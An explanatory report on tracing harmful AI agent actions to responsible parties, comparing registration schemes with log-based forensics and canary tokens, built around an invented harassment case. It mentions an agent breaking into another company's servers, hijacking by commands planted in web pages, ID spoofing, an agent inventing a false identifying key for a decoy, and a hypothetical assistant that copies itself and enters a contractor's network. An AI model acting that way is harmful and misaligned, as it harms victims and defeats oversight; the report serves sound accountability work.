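# Tracing AI Incidents to Those Responsible: Advance Registration and After-the-Fact Forensics

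## What it means to trace an AI incident to someone responsible

Attribution means linking an AI system's harmful output, or an AI agent's harmful action, to the system, the account and the person or organisation behind it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Proposals for attributing agents' actions fall into two broad groups. Some would have people register models, deployments or agents before anything goes wrong. Others rely on working backwards from the harm through logs, content and other traces.

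In an invented case, a schoolteacher named Marta receives fourteen messages over one weekend from a number she does not recognise. The first asks her to settle a debt. By Sunday the messages name the school where she works and warn that someone will wait for her outside it. Marta owes nobody money, and she wants to know who is responsible for the messages.

A small debt-collection firm set up an agent and told it to recover overdue invoices. An employee added that it should be persistent. One phone number in the firm's file had a wrong digit. The agent runs on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), which the firm rents access to from a hosting company. Nobody in the story yet has all these facts in one place.

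### Who is involved and what each can see

Writers on the subject use different names for the same parties. The company that trained the model is its developer. The hosting company, which runs the model on its servers for paying accounts, is the model provider. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls such a company a deployer, while *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls it a vendor. One company is often both the developer and the model provider, as OpenAI is when it sells access to models it trained. The debt-collection firm is the operator, since it set the agent up and put it to work. The employee who typed the instruction is a user, and Marta is the affected person. A messaging service sits between her and the firm.

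| Party | In Marta's case | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that published the open-weight model | How its model behaves in its own tests | This deployment |
| Model provider | The hosting company | Text entering and leaving the model, with time, session and account | What the agent does with that text outside the model |
| Operator | The debt-collection firm | Its instructions, tools and case file | That the number belongs to a stranger |
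| User | The employee | Whatever the agent reports back | Messages the employee never opens |
| Messaging service | The phone network or app | The sending number and its traffic | The model and account behind the sender |
| Affected person | Marta | The messages and the number | Everything upstream of the number |

Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs the model can in principle access the inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy.

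The evidence that would help Marta is therefore split between her and the hosting company. She has the messages and the sending number, which identify neither the model provider nor the account. The hosting company has a log that links model calls to the firm's account, but the company has no way to know that the text frightened anyone. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap, and define it as the gap between the provider and an "authority", meaning a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that investigates on the victim's behalf. Even if Marta guessed the provider correctly, the provider would have no efficient way to use an ordinary complaint to find one session among the many that ran at the same time. The gap was evident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had no standard way to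 identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about human harassers is also split across organisations, and that investigators with platform records, payment trails and court orders can solve individual cases. They worry about the number of cases, because one operator can run many agents at once and each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

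### Two ways of finding out

A register is a list, made before any incident, of models, deployments or agents and the parties responsible for them. What Marta can learn from it depends on which of these it lists. A register of models would lead her to the developer, which has never heard of the debt-collection firm. A register of deployments might include the firm's debt-recovery service. A register of agents would list the agent itself under an agent ID.

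*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID for an AI system that has two parts. One is a unique identifier for a running instance, which is roughly a single chat session. The other is a set of attributes, such as the name of the company that runs the system or a link to past incidents. Tying the agent to a legal person takes a further step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. Someone authenticates an identity and then links it to the agent or to its actions. The paper compares this to the way licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers. A register could keep the person's name private and release it only to authorised parties, for instance when legal action requires it.

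After-the-fact tracing uses logs, content and other evidence to work out who is responsible once harm has occurred. Investigators might ask the hosting company to search its sessions, compare the messages with the writing patterns of known models, or follow the payments for the phone number. One recent method plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, so that the provider can look for the same content in its logs. These methods don't require the firm to have registered anything, but they do require somebody to have kept records. Like a registration, the hosting company's log predates Marta's complaint, but it doesn't include a declaration from anyone that the agent is theirs.

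### Five questions inside one word

Investigators of computer intrusions learned early that "who did it?" has more than one answer. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin imagines an attack on a US defence computer that comes from a machine in Arkansas owned by an 84-year-old woman. The man at the keyboard is in Greece and belongs to a crime group whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. An investigator could name the machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, and Lin argues that the right choice depends on what the decision-maker wants to do.

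Lin's subject is foul play, but AI agents also cause harm that nobody intended, as in Marta's case. It helps to separate five questions about an AI incident: whether an AI did it at all, which model, which session and account, which person or organisation, and whether that party's conduct caused the harm.

Marta cannot be sure that software wrote to her. If the messages carried a genuine agent ID, a register would immediately confirm that it did. A missing entry would not settle the question, because the sender could be a person or an unregistered agent. Forensic evidence can help. Replies may come faster than anyone could type, or the text may contain a watermark, a hidden signal in AI output. Chan and colleagues compared IDs with existing tools in 2024 and described watermarks as a sign that content came from an AI, with no information about the particular system, though a watermark could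 in principle carry an ID.

Knowing which model was involved matters most to people other than Marta. If the model tends to turn "be persistent" into threats, its developer should fix it and other operators should hear about it. An entry for the agent can list the underlying model, and investigators can sometimes recognise a model from its output. Neither method identifies the sender, since many unrelated customers may rent the same model. An agent's own statement about what it is provides only weak evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker can copy the name of any AI system into a request.

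Finding the session and the account is the hosting company's job. A session is one continuous run of calls to a model, which the provider records against an account. The account identifies a customer, but the firm may run forty agents from a single account, and only the session shows which of them wrote to Marta and on what instructions. If a third party had hijacked the agent by planting commands in a web page it read, the planted text might appear in the session, which can change the outcome. A register entry holds no such history. At most it identifies the agent whose ID the messages carried, and somebody else may have copied that ID, a threat that Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. Provider records are limited too, because companies resell access to models, so the account may belong to an intermediary that has to search its own customers.

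Registers exist to shorten the step from an account or ID to a person or organisation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a state-run identity system for agents in China, breaks the path into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal, the legal person behind it. A register supplies the link from agent to principal. The link from action to agent has to come from a signed record of the action or, where there is none, from conventional evidence. A threatening text to a private phone would probably leave no signed record. After-the-fact tracing goes from the messages to the session and then to whatever name and payment details the account holder gave, which may be false.

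A verified name can still be the wrong one. For example, He and colleagues warn about straw principals, real people who lend their identity for money, under pressure or without knowing it, so that the register leads to someone who did not direct the agent. Several parties may also share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them. Chan and colleagues, who give this example, think binding an agent to one of these parties is useful even when that party is not fully responsible. Marta may not learn any of the names herself, because under the Chinese design a victim has to start a lawful tracing process, and only a legal authority can put the identity together.

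Identifying the firm does not settle whether its conduct caused the harm. OpenAI itself announced that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, so the lawsuit California filed against it on 16 November 2026 is about what the company did, not which company was involved. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. In Marta's case, the firm might blame the model, the hosting company or the client who supplied the wrong number.

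Identity records do not settle an argument of that kind. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who propose their own legal register, argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, treats identity and delegation records as raw material and leaves causation to a later analysis of recorded conduct. Registration and forensics can both provide evidence for that analysis. A register entry may show that the firm had accepted responsibility for supervising the agent, and a session log may show what the firm told it to do.

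Lin's point about purpose applies to Marta too. If she only wants the messages to stop, the hosting company can suspend the account without anyone learning whose it is. To sue, she would need to name the account's owner and say what they did wrong.

### Thin and thick identity

All five questions are about tracing an agent to a person or organisation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law will eventually need more than this. They call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the know-your-customer rules that make banks connect transactions to identifiable people. "Thick" identity means distinguishing AI agents from one another, not just by their principals, by sorting them into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

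In one hypothetical case set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would connect that agent to whoever sent it. Thick identity would also establish how many agents there were, including whether the seventeen copies count as one agent or seventeen.

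Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because even a careful operator cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. They would therefore have the law deter the agent directly with penalties that set back its goals, which cannot work if the penalty falls on the wrong agent. They concede that it is hard to draw the boundaries of agents that copy themselves, change components and vanish, and they propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Their argument assumes that agents have goals of their own and will respond to legal penalties, which not everyone will accept. Blycha and colleagues stay closer to existing law. They observe that nobody can jail an AI system, so the law attributes its actions to legal persons, as a Canadian tribunal did when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misstatements.

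The choice between registers and after-the-fact tracing mainly concerns thin identity, which is also what Marta needs. Suppose the firm restarted its agent on Saturday night with a different model. It would be debatable whether one agent or two had threatened her, but the same firm would have been responsible for running them either way. Investigators still need to tell agents apart to some extent to establish thin identity, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, or they will attribute one agent's act to another agent's owner.

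### Four points of comparison

Registration and after-the-fact tracing can each fail Marta, often because of different gaps in coverage. A register misses any agent whose operator never signed up. Provider logs miss an operator who downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, a case that Chocron and colleagues place outside the scope of their method. Both approaches also affect the privacy of people who did no harm. Most operators on a register will never threaten anyone, and a search for Marta's harasser may include the sessions of thousands of strangers.

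Each method encourages a different form of evasion. A malicious operator can avoid registration by staying off the list or borrowing someone else's name, and can avoid a search of provider logs by not using hosted models. Legal use concerns whether a court or regulator can act on the result. A registry entry might prove that the firm took responsibility for an agent, but not that this agent wrote to Marta. A match in the hosting company's logs might point to the session that produced the threats, but a judge would ask how often such matches are wrong.

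## The case for registering models, deployments and agents in advance

Supporters of registration want to settle who is responsible for an agent before it harms anyone. The debt-collection firm would identify itself when it applied for permission to run its agent, before it had any threats to explain. Marta, or the messaging service on her behalf, could then look up the agent's ID and have the firm's name by Saturday lunchtime.

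Chan and colleagues compare identifiers for AI systems to older kinds of identifier. An aircraft's tail number links it to its maintenance and incident history, and a consumer product's serial number helps its maker recall it and helps a court assign liability. Without something similar for AI systems, they argue, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. American legislators raised the same concern after the Hugging Face attack. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office quotes him as wanting to "find agents and know exactly who's behind them".

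With registration, victims also have to do very little. Chan and colleagues suggest that a chat window could include an icon that shows the agent's ID when the user hovers over it. Marta would not need to know what a session is, guess which hosting company to write to, or persuade that company to search its logs.

Early records are more useful when agents copy themselves or soon shut down. In the home-internet scenario that Arbel and colleagues describe, the open-source agents had been gone for months when the FBI arrived, but an entry made at the start would still exist. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person tells one instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates many descendants, each working on a single target. If every descendant's ID links back to the original, an investigator who catches one can find the instance that started the campaign and, from there,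 the others. The link exists only if the system that starts the copies records it, and someone who runs agents on their own machine can choose not to record it.

A register would also let regulators deal with many agents at once. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, incident reports can attach to one instance, to one user or to every instance of a given version of a system. Suppose the firm's open-weight model had also made threats at six other companies when told to "be persistent". With a register of agents, a regulator could warn every operator whose entry lists that model, and could ask services to refuse those agents until somebody fixed the fault. Without one, the regulator would have to find the other six companies through their victims.

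Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They think IDs are most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact real people, which covers Marta's case. They also want services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how fast those agents can send requests. Such a limit would slow a business that sends thousands of requests an hour but would hardly affect an agent that sends fourteen text messages in a weekend.

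### How registration works and where it can fail

The proposed schemes differ, but most of them involve much the same steps. Suppose the debt-collection firm decides to register its agent.

At enrolment, the firm gives a registrar its company details, names a responsible person and describes the agent. The registrar checks some of this, but how much varies widely. One American proposal, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accept self-attestation, in which a company declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The June discussion draft does not require the company to wait for the result before its agents start work.

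*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that can tie an agent's identity to hardware. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. In the two strongest tiers, an agent must prove that it controls a particular device that the manufacturer vouches for, either a security chip in a computer or a plug-in token. Each device can support only one identity, so registering ten thousand fake agents at these tiers would require ten thousand devices. Other tiers are easier to join, and the lowest accepts software alone. Even the strongest check shows only that a device exists, not who bought it. A registrar that does check names still faces the straw principals that He and colleagues warn about.

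The registrar then issues an identifier and a credential. The identifier is a name that anyone who sees it can copy, so the agent uses the credential to prove that the name is its own, usually with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps the private key secret, and the registrar records the matching public key. If a thief copies the private key, the thief's software can pass as the firm's agent. If the firm gives all forty of its agents the same key, a signature no longer shows which of them acted. Secure hardware can stop a key from leaving the device, but Drake points out that protecting keys does not make them scarce, because some devices that protect keys well also create as many new ones as their owner likes.

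Next, the agent presents the credential with each action. When it contacts a website, its software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of the request, such as the address, the time and a short digest of the content. The website checks the signature against the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts. HTTP Message Signatures, a published internet standard, sets out this procedure, and Drake includes it among the ways for an agent to prove that it controls its key. The signature protects only the parts that were signed, so if the software leaves out the digest, someone could change the content and the check would still pass.

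Chan and colleagues say that before relying on an ID, the recipient needs to know that it arrived unaltered, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent that sent it. The recipient must also trust the issuer. Encrypted connections and signatures deal with most of this. The hardest part is showing that the ID belongs to the agent. Chan and colleagues point to standards that bind an ID to a piece of content, so that nobody can take it from one agent's output and attach it to another's. A valid signature would still not show whether a third party had hijacked the agent, because a hijacked agent still holds its key.

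Presentation is also the step that fails in Marta's case, because an ordinary text message has no field for a signed credential. Her phone shows only a number and some words. A website does have such a field, but a malicious operator can leave it blank, and the website's owner then has to decide whether to turn the agent away.

If an ID does arrive, the recipient looks it up. Chan and colleagues distinguish those who receive an ID by dealing with the agent, such as a user or a website, from auditors and regulators who obtain it some other way, and the two groups may not see the same information. If only government authorities may see the user's verified identity, Marta's lookup could succeed without returning a name. In Drake's registry, each record holds the identifier, its status, its sponsoring registrar and a history of the hardware behind it. Drake accommodates human operators but does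 not require them, so a record may not identify a person. Drake would never delete a record, while Chan and colleagues leave the retention period open and compare it to the fixed periods for which financial institutions keep records.

Entries also go out of date. If the firm switches its agent to a different model, its entry is wrong until an employee updates it, and in the meantime a regulator's warning about the new model will not reach the firm.

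Revoking a credential works only if the services that accept it check whether it is still valid. A website that verified a credential on Monday and saved the result may still admit the agent on Tuesday, after the registrar has withdrawn it. Under Warner's draft, the FTC could deregister a company whose agents break their duties, and large platforms could then refuse all of that company's agents. This would come close to a power to stop many systems at once, but only on the platforms the draft covers, and the phone network that carried Marta's messages would not check registrations.

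Drake's system gives nobody the authority to erase, reassign or revoke an agent's identity. If the governing body suspends a registrar, that registrar can no longer vouch for its agents, but the agents can move to another registrar. Drake wants an agent's history to survive the failure or misconduct of any single organisation, and leaves each service to decide which agents to admit. A regulator trying to halt the agents at all seven companies would have to go through the services that deal with them.

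### Registers of models

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers who owns the company. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The disclosure statements are closer to a register of developers than of models, and their purpose is safety oversight. The state can use them to find out whom to call about a model that turns out to be dangerous. Marta could use them to identify, at most, the company that published the open-weight model, and only if that company is large enough to have to file.

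China's rules do more to help users trace a model. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if they offer generative AI services to the public that can influence public opinion. The regulator publishes the name of each service, the company behind it and its filing number. In 2024 it also told app operators to display the name and filing number of the filed model they use. Someone harmed by a chatbot can therefore use the details in the app to identify the company that filed the model, without technical help.

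The Chinese state uses its filing to vet the content and security of services offered to the public, so the requirement may not cover an agent that a firm runs for its own debt collection. Even if the hosting company had filed, Marta's text messages would not show the filing number.

### Registers of deployments

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name, which may be neither the developer nor the hosting company. The duty covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Article 71 requires the European Commission to run the database and keep most of it public.

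The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the duty to register has little practical effect until then. Providers must still register a system with a listed use even if they conclude that it is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to drop this requirement, but lawmakers kept it.

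An entry gives the provider's name and contact details and the system's purpose. Public bodies must also register their own use of a high-risk system, but most private companies do not have to. If the debt-collection firm had bought a high-risk product, the database would name the seller but not the firm. In any case, the annex includes credit scoring but does not mention chasing unpaid invoices. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, although people have obvious reasons to want to know who is responsible for those systems.

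Government algorithm registers are simpler. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of municipal algorithms in 2020, and the Netherlands followed with a national one in 2022. British government departments publish similar records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. An entry typically explains what an algorithm does and which office is responsible for it. This helps a resident who knows which authority made a decision and wants to understand or contest it, but is little use to someone who receives an unexplained message and doesn't know who sent it.

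### Registers of agents

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a company and letting AIs act in its name. This "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Any act carrying the certificate would be traceable to the owners, however many copies took part. If the seventeen copies in the home-internet scenario had all acted under one company's certificate, an investigator could have looked for a responsible human without deciding whether the copies were one agent or seventeen. Arbel and colleagues do not think enough people would adopt the scheme voluntarily, and they discuss legal mandates.

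The certificate suits transactions, because the other side has a reason to demand it. A lender will not accept a loan application from an A-corp without one, since the law would not treat the application as the company's act. But an AI can threaten a schoolteacher like Marta without a certificate. The scheme could still help her indirectly. Arbel and colleagues stress that AIs cannot run without computing power, and that A-corps would hold the money to pay for it. If the hosting company had sold its service to an A-corp, the hosting company would have a certificate on file. But someone would first have to use after-the-fact tracing to connect the messages to the hosting company and find the right session.

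Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would register the companies that supply agents. Warner wants consumers to be able to send an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them, and the draft's stated aims are to promote competition and make it easier to switch between online services. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to open an interface to agents, and suppliers, including people who run their own agents, would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use it. The bill has since been introduced in the Senate as S. 5051, on 21 July, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, described it soon afterwards as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

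Several features of the June draft would frustrate a victim. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions, but the draft gives access to the user, who may be the person the victim is trying to find. The user could also have told the agent to delete the records. The draft mentions only users, platforms and agents as able to file complaints with the FTC. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not cover agents that take over a person's browser and appear to the platform as that person. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something nobody authorised.

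Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September 2026, each organisation would keep its own list. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, keeping a continuous inventory of them and verifying who built and operates each one with more than "a vendor's word". The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). NIST would have a year after enactment to write them. Most organisations would not have to follow the standards, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply. Axios noted that AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session.

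Gottheimer's office lists GoDaddy and Infoblox among the bill's supporters. Both companies sell services related to the internet's domain name system, so they have a commercial interest in agents having registered names. Infoblox's chief legal officer praises the bill for promoting agent-discovery standards that build on that system.

An internal inventory mainly helps the organisation that keeps it. Hugging Face could not have consulted a list held by OpenAI, and its own inventory could at best have recorded the intruders as unknown agents. Similarly, the debt-collection firm might have a perfect list of its forty agents, but Marta would have no right to see it and no way of knowing that the firm existed.

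### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's government wants a state register that links agents to the people they act for. When it announced the plan in June 2026, press reports gave different reasons for it. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reported that people would no longer have to hand a bot their entire digital identity to let it act for them. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026) reported that the government wanted to track AI systems' decisions. Other headlines said Estonia was granting bots legal rights. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay, describes the plan as more modest. Estonians already have digital identities and ways to delegate authority to one another, and the government would extend these to software acting for a user.

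The draft law that ministries reviewed in the autumn would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by the broadcaster ERR, reports that officials had already cut the plan back. They had originally meant to let both people and companies register, with several agents per person. Under the reduced plan, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, so a company like the debt-collection firm could not sign up.

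Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's e-government, sent the ministries 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised them not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, argues that registration alone does not make an agent secure. He says the agent would also have to prove its identity and sign for its actions about as securely as Estonians do with their national ID card or other digital IDs. Ansper warns that overall security could fall if people gave broad authority to an agent with weaker protection.

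Ansper is talking about security, but the objection also applies to attribution. If a bank accepts an agent code without proof that the agent holds a matching key, anyone who learns the code can use it, and the register will direct investigators to the code's rightful owner. A victim might be worse off than with no register, because an official record would identify the wrong person. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, says that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the worry about legal personhood but not Ansper's objection.

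No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November to create the code by amending the Public Information Act.

### What the registers are for

Few of these schemes exist mainly for attribution. The table lists each one's main purpose and how an outsider might use it to trace an AI system to a responsible party.

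| Register | Chief purpose | What an entry covers | Route to a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act filings | Safety oversight | A large developer | Leads only to the developer |
| China's generative AI filing | Content and security control | A service for the public | Filing number shown in the app |
| EU high-risk database | Transparency and market oversight | A product, or a public body's use of one | Search by product or provider |
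| Government algorithm registers | Transparency | A public body's algorithm | Search by public body |
| AI AGENT Act | Competition and market access | A supplier of agents | Platforms verify registration |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Network security | Agents on one organisation's systems | None for outsiders |
| Estonia's agent code | Delegation, with some attribution | One person's agent | Authorities check the code |
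| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Trust and incident investigation | A running instance | ID shown to whoever deals with the agent |
| Arbel and colleagues' A-corp | Attribution and liability | A company with human owners | Certificate on the company's acts |
| Drake's registry | Lasting identity for agents | An agent, with or without a human operator | Public lookup, perhaps with no human name |

A register's purpose affects what its entries contain and who may read them. Under a competition law, a register may be used to determine whether a platform must open its interface to a supplier, so it only needs to show that the supplier has registered. Under a transparency law, the aim is to inform the public about a system, so a description of the product matters more than a list of the firms that use it. A register for victims would need to name the operator and be searchable by whatever information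 the victim has, which in Marta's case is a phone number. Chan and colleagues' IDs could include the numbers an instance sends from, since they can hold any information about it. The firm would have to record the number and keep it up to date, and the register would have to be open to queries from strangers.

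## The case for tracing agents after an incident through provider logs

The hosting company's logs already link the threats against Marta to the debt-collection firm's account. Supporters of after-the-fact tracing would rather find a good way to search such logs than ask every operator to register in advance.

Investigators trace an agent through provider logs only after a harmful event. A florist whose agent answers questions about opening hours therefore never has to describe it to a registrar, update an entry when the model changes or renew a credential. A universal register would require the florist to do all of this to help the authorities find other people, whose agents had caused harm.

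Tracing also doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation. If a fraud runs on a hosted model, every call goes through an account, whether or not the fraudster has registered anything. Most of the strongest models are available only as hosted services, so an operator who avoids hosted models usually has to settle for a weaker agent. Chocron and colleagues point to intrusion campaigns in which state-backed groups and lone attackers used hosted models, although both had strong reasons to hide.

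The log would also show how the agent came to mention Marta's school, but the provider first has to find the right session. An ordinary search can sometimes find it if the firm's software passes Marta's phone number or the exact text of the threats through the model. But software often fills in phone numbers and names after the model has finished, so the log may not contain them. An agent that breaks into a server may leave only commands and web requests, which thousands of innocent sessions could also have produced.

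### Planting a canary and searching for it

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a canary in text that the agent is about to read. The canary is a distinctive marker that the provider can look for in its log. When the agent passes the text to its model, the provider's log records the canary alongside the account that made the call.

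Suppose Marta hands her conversation over to the messaging service's abuse team on Monday morning. The team replies to the agent from her number and asks whether the messages concern case RD-48213-K, a reference it has just invented. It records that the agent received the reply at 10.42, then sends the reference to every participating provider and asks each to search the sessions active between 10.40 and 10.44. The margin allows for queued calls and differences between clocks.

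Each provider scores those sessions and returns the ones that match, best match first. The provider can then warn the customer, slow or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation or legal process. The search runs inside the provider's systems, so the abuse team sees only the sessions that match.

The narrow window keeps the search fast, because the time it takes depends on how many sessions were running at 10.42, not on the size of the whole archive. Chocron and colleagues searched for an exact string in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that search time rose in proportion to the number of documents. The time roughly halved when they searched the text as tokens, the units into which a model breaks text. Providers already store text in this form.

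When an agent does not accept replies, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there. If the agent is working through a company's staff list, the authority can plant them in the inboxes of the next few employees. For an agent moving through a computer network, the authority can leave a file that raises an alert when opened, then use the time of the alert to search the logs. A wrong guess yields no evidence, but it does not incriminate anyone, because a canary that no agent reads never enters a log.

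Security companies already sell decoys for intruding agents. One decoy asks questions of any agent it finds exploring a network. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that it fooled agents every time in the company's own tests. But when the decoy asked one agent for an identifying key, the agent made one up. A log search avoids that problem because it does not rely on the agent's answers.

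There is independent evidence that planted text reaches commercial models. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages) its own set of invented details, such as a person's home town. They then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which scrapers had supplied which chatbots, including some scrapers the companies had not disclosed.

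They also found that chatbots sometimes answer from stored copies of a page, which makes searching logs by time less reliable. A model may read the canary days after the visit the investigator recorded, and several unrelated sessions may read the same copy. This problem does not arise when the canary is in a private reply to one agent.

A more basic restriction is that the agent must still be reading messages. If the firm had switched its agent off on Sunday night, the abuse team's reply on Monday would never have entered a log. Earlier text can partly solve this, because Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long text that the agent read as a canary, provided it is unique within the search window. If Marta had answered on Saturday that she taught chemistry and had never borrowed money from anyone, the provider could search for her sentence at the time shown on her phone.

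### Exact text and recognisable habits

The invented case number is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call lexical. The provider finds it by matching the string, which works well as long as the string reaches the model unchanged. But ordinary software can alter or drop it. A voice agent may transcribe a reference code incorrectly. A browsing agent may strip a page down to its main text or read only a summary, and an agent with a long history may shorten old messages.

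A semantic canary is content that a detector can recognise by its meaning, style or structure, even if the exact words change. The abuse team might write Marta's replies so that they keep naming particular streets, give times to the minute and answer objections before the agent raises them. A summary or translation may preserve these patterns even though it changes every sentence. The provider needs a trained detector to find them, which can be a small classifier that reads the session's text or a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

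Many people give times to the minute, so no single habit would identify Marta's conversation. The authority therefore plants a combination of k properties, chosen at random from a longer list. It keeps the selection secret from the operator and tells the provider to report any session in which the detector finds at least m of these properties. If K is the set of planted properties and P(x) is the set the detector finds in session x, the session matches when |P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m.

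A lower m finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that k is five, each habit turns up by chance in 10% of unrelated sessions, and the detector finds 90% of the habits the authority planted. If the habits occur independently, requiring all five finds only 59% of the true matches and produces one false match in 100,000 unrelated sessions. Requiring three of the five finds 99% of the true matches but produces about 860 false ones in 100,000.

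Habits are not independent, since someone who gives times to the minute may also quote exact sums of money. Chocron and colleagues therefore measured false matches directly on unmarked material. They also checked how often each property appeared in 500 ordinary examples and chose properties with similar, moderate frequencies.

### The experiments

For conversations, Chocron and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to generate 200,000 exchanges on everyday subjects. Each exchange had twelve turns, six by the user. The list contained 30 writing habits. For each habit in the draw, the model rewrote one of the user's turns to show it without changing the meaning. About 180,000 unmarked conversations represented the unrelated sessions.

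For web agents, they marked pages from a sample of 10,000 taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with roughly 200,000 unmarked pages. Most of the 28 properties on this list were kinds of site, such as a small local business, a government office or a sports club.

The third setting used a hacking agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B, another small model. The agent tried to find hidden strings in fifteen practice websites with deliberate security flaws. The researchers rewrote the sites' pages to have properties from the web list and used 150 sessions on unmarked pages to measure false matches.

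In the table below, recall is the share of marked sessions (or pages) that the search found, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked ones that it wrongly reported. The last column shows how many false matches that rate would produce among 10,000 unrelated sessions.

| Setting | Planted (k) | Needed (m) | Recall | False-match rate | False matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
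| Conversation, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web, stricter | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web, strictest | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Cyber, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

With five planted properties, recall was about the same in all three settings, but the false-match rates differed widely. More than one in ten unrelated web pages matched. Requiring all five properties cut that to one in fifty, but the search then missed about one in seven marked pages.

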